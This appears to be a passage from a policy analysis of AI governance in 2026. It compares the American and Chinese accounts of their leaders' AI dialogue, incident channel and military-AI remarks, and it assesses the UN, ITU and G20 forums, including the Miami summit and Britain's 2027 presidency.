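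The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues still wrote in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel's three-year mandate gives it time to answer them, but the dialogue that is supposed to use its findings has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, the month before the Geneva summit.

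AI companies were also choosing between forums. In early July, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members, about 44 in all, include leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Several of the largest American AI companies therefore joined a body run by a UN agency in the same month that their government sent an adviser to the UN dialogue. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Connecting them would bring the companies customers without requiring the companies to accept any limits.

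Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the UN meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and couldn't see what would come next, given the change of leadership at the UN and relations between the great powers. Both views are reasonable after one session. A forum that includes every government is a good place to find out what governments want, but the two countries with 90% of that computing power were always likely to settle their most sensitive issues elsewhere.

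### The American and Chinese accounts of their talks

The US and China had held no official dialogue on AI for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start one, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump confirmed the agreement only loosely. When Fox News asked him whether there was any agreement on guardrails, he answered, "We talked about it," according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

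Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators later claimed the United States had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. China's eagerness to announce the dialogue in May suggests that Beijing wanted it at least as much as Washington did.

#### September in Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published readouts. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday night, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its English text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The American wording below comes from a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

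| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
| New dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
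| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' descriptions of the dialogue's purpose are identical except for the last word. Two press offices would not have written the same sentence independently, so officials almost certainly negotiated it together and then each used their own government's name for the technology. The governments therefore did agree to the dialogue and the channel, at least in wording.

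The renaming appears only in the American account. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". When Trump raised it, Xi may have said something polite or agreed that the Americans could call it whatever they liked. The Chinese ministry released its English text hours after seeing the White House's claim and still wrote "AI" throughout. Xinhua also used the ordinary term in its account of the leaders' next meeting, two months later. If the Chinese government agreed to the new name, it hasn't adopted it.

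The accounts also differ in tone. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet, gives a fuller version of the private talks. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths and not guard against each other, and Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that they should cooperate more. The report probably follows a Chinese official account. Stan reported that Kratsios was cooler in addressing the American public, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump could have made those remarks to Xi and also agreed with Kratsios, but each government chose to publicise the part that suited it.

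Neither the United States nor China defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each country would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in the talks before the summit, where the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That proposal would be a usable starting point. Without an agreed definition, a government can avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by deciding that it doesn't count.

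The channel could still be useful, because officials who already know whom to call can sort out a misunderstanding faster. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

#### November in Shenzhen

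Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In China's account, published in Russian by Xinhua as *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. That passage does not describe an agreement. Trump used the occasion to reject global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

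The next day, Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The only related line in Xinhua's account is Xi's general call for human control.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that commitment in their readouts. It covered one kind of decision, so its meaning was fairly clear. Bessent's version covers every military decision made with AI, from choosing a target to ordering spare parts, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

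The exchange Bessent described probably took place. Xi had just talked about human control, and Trump may well have agreed with him out loud. But a spoken agreement between two leaders is different from a commitment that their armed forces have to plan around, which usually appears in both governments' accounts. For now it is safest to treat the military agreement as one American official's description of a conversation.

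| Claim | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders agreed in May to start an AI dialogue | Informal remarks only | Announced by the foreign ministry |
| They agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel | In the fact sheet | In the readout |
| They agreed in September to say "super intelligence" | In the fact sheet | Missing |
| They agreed in November on humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Only Xi's general call for human control |

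Private talks between two governments are quick and include the countries whose decisions matter most for the riskiest AI systems, but they are hard for anyone else to check. A summit declaration may be vague, but all the governments that sign it agree to the same text.

### The G20 in Miami and after

The next test of international coordination on AI is the G20 leaders' meeting, which the United States will host near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Xi Jinping intends to attend, according to the Chinese readout from September. The G20 includes the members a serious AI agreement would need, among them the United States, China, India and the EU, and is small enough for them to negotiate directly.

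As host of the G20 summit in Miami, the United States will press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to a White House official in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The Americans had already cut back the agenda generally, according to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), who expected the summit to serve mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Technology is still one of the themes. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), a publication for the event, describes the aim as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", adopting Trump's term "super intelligence".

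A government can host a forum to keep something from happening, a use that discussions of forum shopping tend to miss. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a new AI body in any year. As host, it can also keep the idea off the agenda, which is less awkward than refusing it publicly.

Britain holds the G20 presidency for one year, in 2027, and Burnham has chosen the group's November summit for his Manchester Compact, five months after the AI summit in Geneva. The choice is striking because Britain founded the AI summit series. But as G20 president, Britain will write the first draft for a group that includes both the United States and China, whereas in Geneva it would be one of perhaps a hundred guests at a summit where Switzerland sets the motto and writes the draft.

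Choosing the G20 has drawbacks for Burnham. Most developing countries have no seat there, and any member can reject the text, including the United States, which has spent 2026 asking the group to leave AI alone. He could reduce the risk of rejection by first using the Geneva summit to find out which of his proposed guardrails other governments would accept and to build support for them. The overlap between the two forums would then be helpful, but this depends on British and Swiss officials starting to talk well before June.
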